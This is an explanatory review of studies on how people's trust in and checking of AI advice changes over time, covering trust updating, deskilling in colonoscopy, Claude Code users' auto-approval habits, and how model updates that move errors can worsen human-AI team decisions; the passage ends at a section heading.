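The radiologist needs to know the AI's error rate to use the 4.2% threshold, and a run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of that rate than most people would expect. An AI with error rate p gets 50 independent cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)^50, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. Fifty correct outputs in a row therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 6%, so the AI's error rate could still be high enough that she should check it. She would need 71 correct outputs in a row to rule out an error rate above 4.2%, and about 720 for the 0.4% threshold.

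Her checks miss one error in five, so even an error rate of 7.3% is compatible with 50 outputs that all looked right to her. If only five of the 50 were for children's wrists, the AI could be wrong on 45% of children's wrists. Once she stops checking, she learns almost nothing from further outputs, because she no longer finds out which were right.

Without feedback on an AI's accuracy, people use other signs of quality, such as how often it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had online participants predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. For the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin chose ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently, though not always correctly. The AI matched the pilot group's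 majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, and participants never saw the right answers. In the next ten cases, participants relied more on the AI if it had agreed with them more often.

An operator's agreement with an AI is a reasonable clue to its accuracy if her confident answers are usually right and the AI makes different mistakes from hers. But a radiologist who always overlooks one kind of fracture will find nothing wrong with an AI that overlooks it too. She will also think less of an AI that finds those fractures, even though it could help her most.

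In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the AI had got either 50% or 80% of them right. Participants then relied on the AI more when the figure was higher, and their earlier agreement with it no longer made much difference. This is encouraging for hospitals, which could publish the AI's accuracy on their own X-rays. But a radiologist can't tell from a single overall figure which cases to check.

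### First impressions and visible errors

The first cases an operator sees can still affect how much she relies on an AI many cases later. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 AI-labeled pictures of insects and other arthropods to people who had studied entomology and people who hadn't. The AI labeled 19 pictures correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some participants saw all the correctly labeled pictures first, others saw all the incorrectly labeled ones first, and everyone rated their trust after every five pictures.

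Whether the AI's right or wrong labels came first made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the AI either way and overestimated its accuracy. They presumably couldn't recognize most of its mistakes. Among the experts, those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and barely raised it, although the AI then labeled 19 pictures in a row correctly. Only 8 of these 27 experts wrote afterwards that their trust had grown, and 5 wrote that it had fallen. One had noticed the improvement but still distrusted the AI because its early mistakes were "too scandalous".

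The experts were right to distrust a system that was wrong more than half the time. But if the AI had improved after its early errors, for instance through an update, they would have kept rejecting good advice. Nourani and colleagues also measured trust and beliefs about accuracy, so the experts' reliance might have recovered faster than their ratings.

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake came to prefer human judgment, a tendency called algorithm aversion. This reaction can be unreasonable if humans make more mistakes than the algorithm but theirs go unnoticed. Experience can therefore lead people to check an AI more or less, depending partly on whether its errors are visible and when they occur.

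What people hear about an AI before they use it also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of dark and light cells with an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. They made errors on 13% of these images if they had heard that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 20% if they had heard the equivalent statement that it was correct 80% of the time, and 29% if they had heard nothing. The warning did not seem to make people worse at using correct advice.

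### Beliefs carried from one task to another

Many people now use one AI for several kinds of work, so they can carry expectations from one task to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people. Each person did ten trials of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on the picture questions. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

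Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. For example, someone who left the picture questions thinking the AI was 85% accurate would start travel planning with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who left the grammar task thinking it was 45% accurate. The 3-point figure accounts for some people being generally more optimistic about AI; a simpler analysis gave about 4 points. These beliefs also affected reliance. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability.

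The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because the same system was supposedly doing all three tasks, and good work on one is some evidence of general ability. But how much trust users should carry over depends on how closely an AI's abilities on different tasks are correlated, which users seldom know. For example, a radiologist who sees that an AI drafts letters well has learned little about how well it reads wrist scans.

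The same experiment tested how quickly people learn within a task, using Bayes' rule as the standard. The calculation treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of imagined earlier cases. If she starts with belief p and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen S cases, then after c correct and f wrong answers her belief should be

(S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Under the rule, someone who starts at 70% with S equal to 10 should fall to 7 ÷ 11, or 64%, after one wrong answer. The researchers estimated S by asking participants beforehand what they would believe after one right or wrong answer. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, so this person would have fallen about 3 points instead of 6.

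### When outcomes contradict the AI

Even after seeing dozens of outcomes, people can fail to learn whether an AI's advice is accurate. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 223 physicians treat fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI labelled 30 of each physician's 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups.

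| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 70 | 68 |
| Their rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
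| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group got an effective drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups using only the treated patients. There were roughly 27 treated patients in the first group and 17 in the second, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

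This explanation doesn't fit the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did, so her choices could not make one group look healthier. A typical physician treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which should have been enough to make her doubt the drug. Yet physicians rated it as moderately effective even for that group.

Vinas and colleagues consider whether it was sensible for the physicians to defer to the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues reply that deference might justify the treatment decisions but not the ratings, which the physicians could have based on the recoveries they saw. The second experiment supports that reply. Neither experiment had a group that saw no labels,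 and people often believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so it is less clear how much of the problem came from the AI. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this AI's reliability did not predict how closely they followed it.

### A model with hidden states

Researchers have also tried to predict reliance from one case to the next. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of several trust states that nobody can observe directly. The chance that she starts in each state depends on her background and the first case. The chance that she then moves to another state depends on her current state, the next case, its stakes and what happened last time. The chance that she accepts the AI's advice depends on her current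 state. The researchers fit these probabilities to people's actual decisions.

The researchers fitted the model to data from 245 online participants, each of whom judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right about 15 of the 20, and participants learned the correct answer each time. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one. A model with three states fitted best, and the researchers labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each accepted the AI's advice.

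People with high trust were 15 percentage points more likely to keep it after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. Correct advice also made people with medium trust 12 points less likely to fall to low trust. It did less to raise trust, making a rise slightly more likely only when people had rejected the advice and then learned that the AI was right. The radiologist's trust would therefore stay mostly the same through a long run of correct boxes, but might rise after she learned that she had wrongly dismissed one. Trust also changed less when mistakes had worse consequences.

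Oddly, people with low trust were 19 points more likely to remain in that state after accepting correct advice than after accepting incorrect advice. People in that state seldom accept advice, so the estimate may rest on very few decisions.

The model predicted people's decisions better than a cost-benefit model, in which participants estimate the AI's accuracy from its record and choose the action with the better expected payoff. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that an emotional response, trust, drives reliance. But they didn't ask participants how they felt, and the model's hidden state could equally be a belief or a habit. Their cost-benefit model also left out the effort of thinking about a case, so its poorer performance isn't evidence against the view that people check less to save effort.

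### The belief update gate

The Delft result that people learn at about half the proper speed is an average. It could arise because everyone adjusts their beliefs half as far as they should, or because half of them adjust fully and the rest don't adjust at all. The same researchers reanalyzed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) to separate these possibilities. For each response to feedback, they examined whether the reported belief changed at all and, if it did, how far.

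In 67% of trials, people did not change their reported belief about the AI's accuracy. Across all analysable trials, they updated their beliefs at 0.49 times the Bayesian rate, but in trials where they changed their report, they updated at 0.95 times that rate. Reports changed somewhat more often when the outcome was further from what the person expected, though this is only an association. If someone thinks the AI is 80% accurate, a correct answer differs from her expectation by 20 points and a wrong answer by 80, so she is more likely to change her report after a wrong answer.

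The figure of 0.95 overstates how well people learn, because it excludes every time they left their report unchanged. Some of those unchanged reports probably reflect a real failure to learn, though others may come from participants who rounded a small change to zero or grew tired of moving the slider. Participants whose reports never changed in all 30 trials had seen outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's, but by the end of a task their beliefs were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for other participants.

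Many participants' reports were best described as unchanging in one task but not in the others, so this evidence doesn't support dividing operators into learners and non-learners. The distinction is still useful for deciding how to help. An operator who responds too weakly to each outcome will learn with more feedback, but one who isn't registering outcomes may need to see them differently, for example as a monthly count of the AI's errors.

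### Reasonable economy or complacency?

A fall in checking could be a sensible response to a good AI, or it could be complacency. The radiologist may have learned that the AI is usually right and now spend her time where it does more good, or she may have stopped paying attention and would have done so however accurate the AI was. The effort of checking cannot explain all of the experimental results. Physicians in the drug study and participants in the Delft experiment saw every outcome without having to do anything, and many still failed to use what they saw, although keeping a mental tally also takes effort.

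The two views predict different behavior when checking becomes more valuable. Suppose a hospital adds seeded cases until the AI error rate the radiologist encounters is well above her break-even point, and lets her see the outcomes. If she had been economizing, she should start checking more. If she doesn't, the hospital can tell her the new error rate. If she then checks more, that would mean she had been reasoning sensibly from an outdated belief. If she still doesn't, and a missed error would matter enough to her to justify the time, complacency is the better explanation.

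The cases a radiologist stops checking can also suggest why she checks less. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of adults' wrist images and 8% of children's, she reads 100 of each, and checking catches 80% of the AI's errors. If she checks only the children's images, she misses about 2.6 errors. If she checks a random half of each group, she does the same amount of work but misses about 5.4. A radiologist who knew these rates and wanted to save effort would cut back on checking adults first, but would still check a few in case the AI got worse. An equal decline in both groups would suggest that she is complacent or doesn't know where the AI fails.

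None of the experiments described here made this comparison, and a single session is probably too short for a checking habit to form and then fade. Researchers would have to follow operators at work for weeks or months.

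## What have studies lasting weeks, months or years found?

Studies that followed people for weeks or longer found that reliance rose in some groups and fell in others. Programmers gave a coding agent more freedom as they gained experience, while judges in two American states gradually used risk scores less. The best-known long studies in medicine test whether doctors who get used to an AI become worse at working without it.

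### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

The largest dataset comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed how people used Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent edits files and runs commands, and at the time it asked the user's permission before each action unless the user switched on auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

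Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions behind them. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users supervise the agent no less, but do so by watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

A less reassuring interpretation is that users have become complacent, and interrupt more only because they no longer stop the agent by refusing actions before they run. Suppose a new user reviews 40 actions one at a time and refuses two. Months later, she auto-approves another 40 and interrupts once. Her interruptions have risen from none to one, but she stops the agent half as often.

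Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some came from users who had enough help to continue alone. The technology news site The Decoder concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", but the difference is larger per session than per turn. If every turn carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one interruption in a four-turn session rises with experience from about 19% to 31%.

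Anthropic mentions two other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some may just be changing a default setting they dislike. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been more willing to let the agent work alone from the start. Averages for each level of experience don't show how much any one person changed.

Anthropic also released new models during the period. The company argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, since the length of the longest turns rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without a jump at each release. This is weak evidence, because people may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth rise.

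Between August and December, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less was probably appropriate if the agent really had improved that much, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, and the difference remained after controlling for task type and model family. Experts' sessions also ended in verified success more than twice as often. This partly supports the reassuring interpretation, because the people who delegated most were also the best able to judge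 the results. But knowing a subject is different from having experience with the agent, and Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97% of permission requests when the company decided to make an automated check the default on most plans. Users may have approved many of those requests with little scrutiny, so those who switched to auto-approval may have given up less oversight than the figures suggest.

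Interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, can help explain why people check less. Most described weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, roughly as discussed in the previous section. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far. Some said they did this knowingly, but another said that, when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." One participant started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Each person gave only one interview, so these accounts of change rely on memory.

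The same researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that caused visible failures, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. People who plan to step in only when they see something go wrong can therefore miss silent defects.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Cars with partial automation raise a similar problem, although they act under the driver's supervision instead of giving advice. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver assistance for a month. About half had a car that could both keep its lane and control its speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the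 beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The automation presumably stayed the same throughout, so the likely cause is a change in the drivers, but the group was very small.

In a later IIHS trial, drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot learned to respond to the car's attention reminders before the reminders escalated, but they did not necessarily watch the road more. A safety team that counted only escalated reminders would have recorded an improvement even if drivers were no more attentive.

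### Growing agreement with an AI that was always right

People may also come to agree with an AI more because its advice is good. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and judged them again. The chatbot tried to persuade people who were wrong and encouraged those who were right.

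Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points during the conversations, and participants who began with a wrong answer changed it 81% of the time.

Rani and colleagues measured participants' agreement with the AI by searching the conversations for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense". Agreement rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. The researchers had tested the AI on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so following it was the best policy throughout. The experiment therefore could not detect over-reliance, and the growing agreement may have been reasonable.

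The chatbot's behavior also changed, although Rani and colleagues name only one model. It questioned participants less and offered more analysis of its own. The measure of such questions fell from 36% to about 26%. Phrases of agreement may have become more common because participants had more statements to agree with, even if their willingness to follow advice did not change.

### Judges who returned to old habits

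Reliance can also fade. In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but gradually moved back towards their earlier habits over the following years. In Virginia, where judges see risk scores when sentencing, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges appeared to use them less over time.

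Kentucky replaced its risk score with a different one in 2013, so the tool changed as well as the judges' habits. It is also hard to tell whether judges relied on the scores too little, partly because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges also have to weigh a defendant's freedom against the risk of release, and they can accept the estimated risk but disagree about how much is acceptable. Releases rose slightly after the 2011 law, and so did missed court dates and crimes by defendants awaiting trial, which gave judges some reason for caution.

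Kentucky's judges may have differed from the programmers partly because the law imposed the score on them, and because a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face public criticism. Claude Code's users mostly wanted its help and could often test the result by running the code.

### Relying on a tool without fully trusting it

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A scheduling tool estimated what each driver could earn in every hour of the week and recommended when to work. Over repeated trials, drivers trusted the tool more and were more willing to plan with it if they thought its estimates had been accurate.

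Showing drivers a range of possible earnings raised their trust, although the researchers had predicted that making the uncertainty visible would lower it. More detailed estimates and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. Over-reliance is hard to measure in this setting because a driver who follows the recommended schedule never learns what they would have earned during other hours.

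In a 2025 field study by Patricia Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. According to a summary of the study in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), their trust depended on the system's transparency and consistency and on their own values, as well as on good performance.

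De Jong thinks such studies track trust and reliance over time but leave out an important outcome: whether people keep their ability to reason without the AI.

### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Researchers can use colonoscopy to measure doctors' unaided skill in ordinary work. During the examination, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

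In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5).

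Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who grew used to the AI became less focused and less motivated without it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely altered the result. However, the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying.

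Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that a change in patients or workload lowered detection in examinations with and without AI.

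Much of the fall also came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues say this may have happened at the centres that started highest. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

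If the skill loss is real, a trial that alternates between AI and unaided work may overstate the AI's benefit, because using the AI makes the unaided work worse. Within the second period, the AI seemed to raise detection by 3 percentage points, from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with the AI was still 3 points lower than in the months before anyone used it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation among the other possible explanations for that study's result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested for deskilling in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without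 AI, then with it, then without it again, and the AI's software version stayed the same. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, almost none of the gain remained.

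This result doesn't straightforwardly refute the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was no longer available. The Norwegian team suggests that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The results for experienced doctors are also uncertain enough to be compatible with a fall of about 5 points, close to the one in Poland.

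The less experienced doctors reached the last phase almost two years after their first colonoscopy in the trial, and ordinary practice over that period could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. Practice could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after the AI was introduced and doctors who already detected many adenomas improved faster. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results when working independently, but the study included only six people.

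In the misinformation study, participants also judged new items alone after each conversation with the chatbot. Their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items. When they were tested at the start of each session, before using the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. A lasting loss of skill should have appeared in both tests. Tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot fits the pattern better, but the researchers could not tell these apart without a group that never used AI.

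Participants' own accounts would not have settled whether they were learning from the AI. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as having grown more confident that the AI was teaching them, but the group's accuracy without the AI fell over the month. The classification is also shaky, because the paper uses one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

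### Following right and wrong advice

The long studies differ in what they measured and in how far the AI stayed the same.

| Study | People and period | What the researchers measured | Did the AI change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code users, late 2025 to early 2026 | Auto-approvals and interruptions | Yes, with new model releases |
| IIHS and MIT | 20 drivers, one month | Signs of disengagement | Probably not |
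| Rani and colleagues | 67 people, four weeks | Phrases of agreement, and accuracy with and without AI | One named model, but its conversations changed |
| Stevenson | Over a million Kentucky cases, several years | Bail decisions | Yes, in 2013 |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors, six months | Unaided detection | One system |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, up to three and a half years | Detection before, during and after AI use | No |

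None of them measured the acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so they can't show whether people's reliance became more appropriate.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child abuse hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a miscalculated score, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which may have helped them recognise a score that did not fit. The comparison can't show whether staff would also have noticed when a correctly calculated score misjudged the danger to a child.

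## What happens when an update moves the model's errors?

If an update moves a model's errors to cases an operator no longer checks, she may make more mistakes than before, even if the new model is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and in a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They tested it on people and proposed a way to train models to avoid the problem.

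### How a better model can produce worse decisions

In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to decide whom to enrol in an expensive support programme when they leave hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients, and she doesn't know about them.

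A hypothetical example shows how this could do harm. Suppose 300 of her 1,000 patients are elderly. The old model makes 50 errors, none of them on elderly patients. She accepts its advice on elderly patients without checking it and catches 80% of its errors on everyone else, so she misses 10. She and the model together are right 99% of the time.

The new model makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, so the doctor catches none of them. The model's accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%, but the accuracy of the doctor and the model together has fallen from 99% to 98%. If the 20 errors had been among the old model's 50, she would have caught 16 of them and missed only 4.

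An update can do harm even if only some of its errors fall on the elderly. If *e* of the 20 do, and she catches 80% of the rest, the number that survive is

*e* + 0.2 × (20 − *e*) = 4 + 0.8*e*

That is more than the original 10 once *e* reaches 8.

### Compatible updates and the compatibility score

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's expectations. An update is locally compatible with an operator's mental model of the AI if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and she trusts the AI. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case the old version got right, which makes it locally compatible for every operator.

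An update whose new errors all fall on younger patients would be locally compatible for this doctor, because she checks the advice on them. It might not be for a colleague who has learned to trust the model on, say, patients with no earlier admissions. A developer with many users can't easily track what each of them believes or give each a different version, so Bansal and colleagues suggest aiming for global compatibility. Perfect compatibility is hard to achieve, so they measure how close an update comes:

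compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

The table applies this to the doctor's patients. The last column adds a case in which the new model makes 20 errors on younger patients whom the old model got right.

| | Old model | New errors on the elderly | Errors among the old 50 | New errors on younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
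| Errors that survive | 10 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Doctor and model together | 99% | 98% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Compatibility score | | 0.979 | 1 | 0.979 |

The harmful update scores 930 ÷ 950, or 0.979, which is the lowest possible score for an update from 95% to 98% accuracy. The new model makes only 20 errors, so it can lose at most 20 of the old model's 950 right answers. In general, if the new model is at least as accurate as the old one, the lowest possible score is (old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) ÷ old accuracy. This is always close to 1 for very accurate models, so a high score is little reassurance that an update is harmless.

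Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 only if the new model fails on every case the old one got right. They write that it is 0 if all the new model's errors are new, but in this example all 20 errors are new and the score is above 0. The share of errors that are new is still a useful figure, and here it would have been a much clearer warning to the hospital.

The score is also the same for the harmful update and the harmless one in the last column, because it doesn't depend on which cases the doctor checks. A hospital could get closer to local compatibility by calculating the score separately for patients for whom doctors usually accept the advice. Among the elderly, the harmful update scores 280 ÷ 300, or 0.933, and the harmless one scores 1.

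### The experiment

To test the argument, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong. For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's answer or chose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

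| | Accept | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right | +4 cents | 0 |
| Marvin is wrong | −16 cents | 0 |

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A worker who always accepted its recommendations would earn nothing on average, because 80 gains of 4 cents cancel out 20 losses of 16 cents. To make money, workers had to use the feedback after each object to learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong. For example, it might be wrong on objects that were both blue and square.

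The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85% of the time, with a different kind of update for each of three groups:

- In one group, the error boundary stayed the same.
- In the compatible group, it became narrower, for example shrinking from blue squares to small blue squares.
- In the incompatible group, it moved to include objects that Marvin used to get right.

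Workers with the incompatible update performed worse than they would have with no update, although Marvin had become more accurate. Their performance stabilised again as they learned the new boundary. The compatible update improved performance.

Under these payoffs, an update that made Marvin more accurate could still sharply reduce a worker's earnings. A worker who had learned the original boundary perfectly would accept the 80% of answers that were right and earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. If the update moved all of Marvin's errors to objects she used to accept and she kept her old habits, she would accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones in every 100 rounds. She would then earn 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents per 100 rounds, or 0.2 cents a round. If she learned the new boundary perfectly, she would earn 3.4 cents a round. The update could therefore raise her earnings by only 0.2 cents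 a round, but could lower them by 3 cents if she kept her old habits.

A worker in the compatible group could keep her old habits and still earn 3.2 cents. She would gain from the update only if she discovered that Marvin was now right about large blue squares. So even a compatible update can leave an operator checking the model's advice more than she needs to.

The effect should also shrink when a model improves greatly. Someone who accepted every answer from a Marvin that was right 97% of the time would earn 3.4 cents a round, more than someone who could always tell when the original Marvin was right. The argument is strongest when an update slightly improves a model that people already use well.

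### How well does the argument apply outside the game?

An update can do this kind of harm only if the operator has learned something specific about the old model. Suppose a second doctor has no idea where the model errs and checks 700 of the 1,000 patients at random, which is as much work as the first doctor does. She catches 80% of the errors among the patients she checks, or 56% of all errors. She misses 22 errors with the old model but only about 9 with the new one, wherever they fall, so the update helps her even though it harms the first doctor, who knew the old model better.

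Many operators may resemble the second doctor. In the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people adjusted their beliefs about an AI at only about half the proper rate, even though they saw every outcome. The game made Marvin's errors unusually easy to learn, because two visible features determined where they occurred. Bansal and colleagues found that workers had more trouble learning error boundaries that involved more features or an element of chance, and most real boundaries presumably do.

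The doctor's feedback is also less clear than the workers'. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will be readmitted, she enrols him in the programme, he stays well, and the programme seems to have worked. Poor feedback makes her less likely to learn the old boundary, but if she does, she will take longer to unlearn it.

Unlike the workers, who knew nothing about the objects, she can sometimes see that a prediction doesn't fit the patient. Hotline staff in Allegheny County were similarly less likely to follow risk scores that had been miscalculated. But this can't protect her elderly patients, because she has stopped looking at the advice on them.

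Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, accepts that performance recovers as people relearn, but sees the danger in the time before it does. The harm depends on how long relearning takes. While the doctor keeps her old habits, the harmful update causes 10 extra errors per 1,000 patients. Once she has learned to check the elderly instead of everyone else, 4 errors per 1,000 remain, 6 fewer than with the old model, and she has 300 patients to check instead of 700. If relearning takes her 1,000 patients, she must see about 1,700 more before the update has prevented as many errors as it caused.

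Another update might arrive before users finish relearning the system's errors. Hatherley describes systems that retrain continuously on new data, whose operators might never finish relearning. Hospitals may also update their own copies of a system separately, so a doctor who works at two hospitals could get different advice about identical patients. Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour, and the newer answer isn't necessarily the right one. The argument is philosophical and takes its evidence about people from the 2019 experiment, so it isn't an independent test of the effect.

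Recovery also requires people to realise that something has changed, but *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) notes that developers often release updates silently or with little explanation.

### Training a model to make fewer new errors

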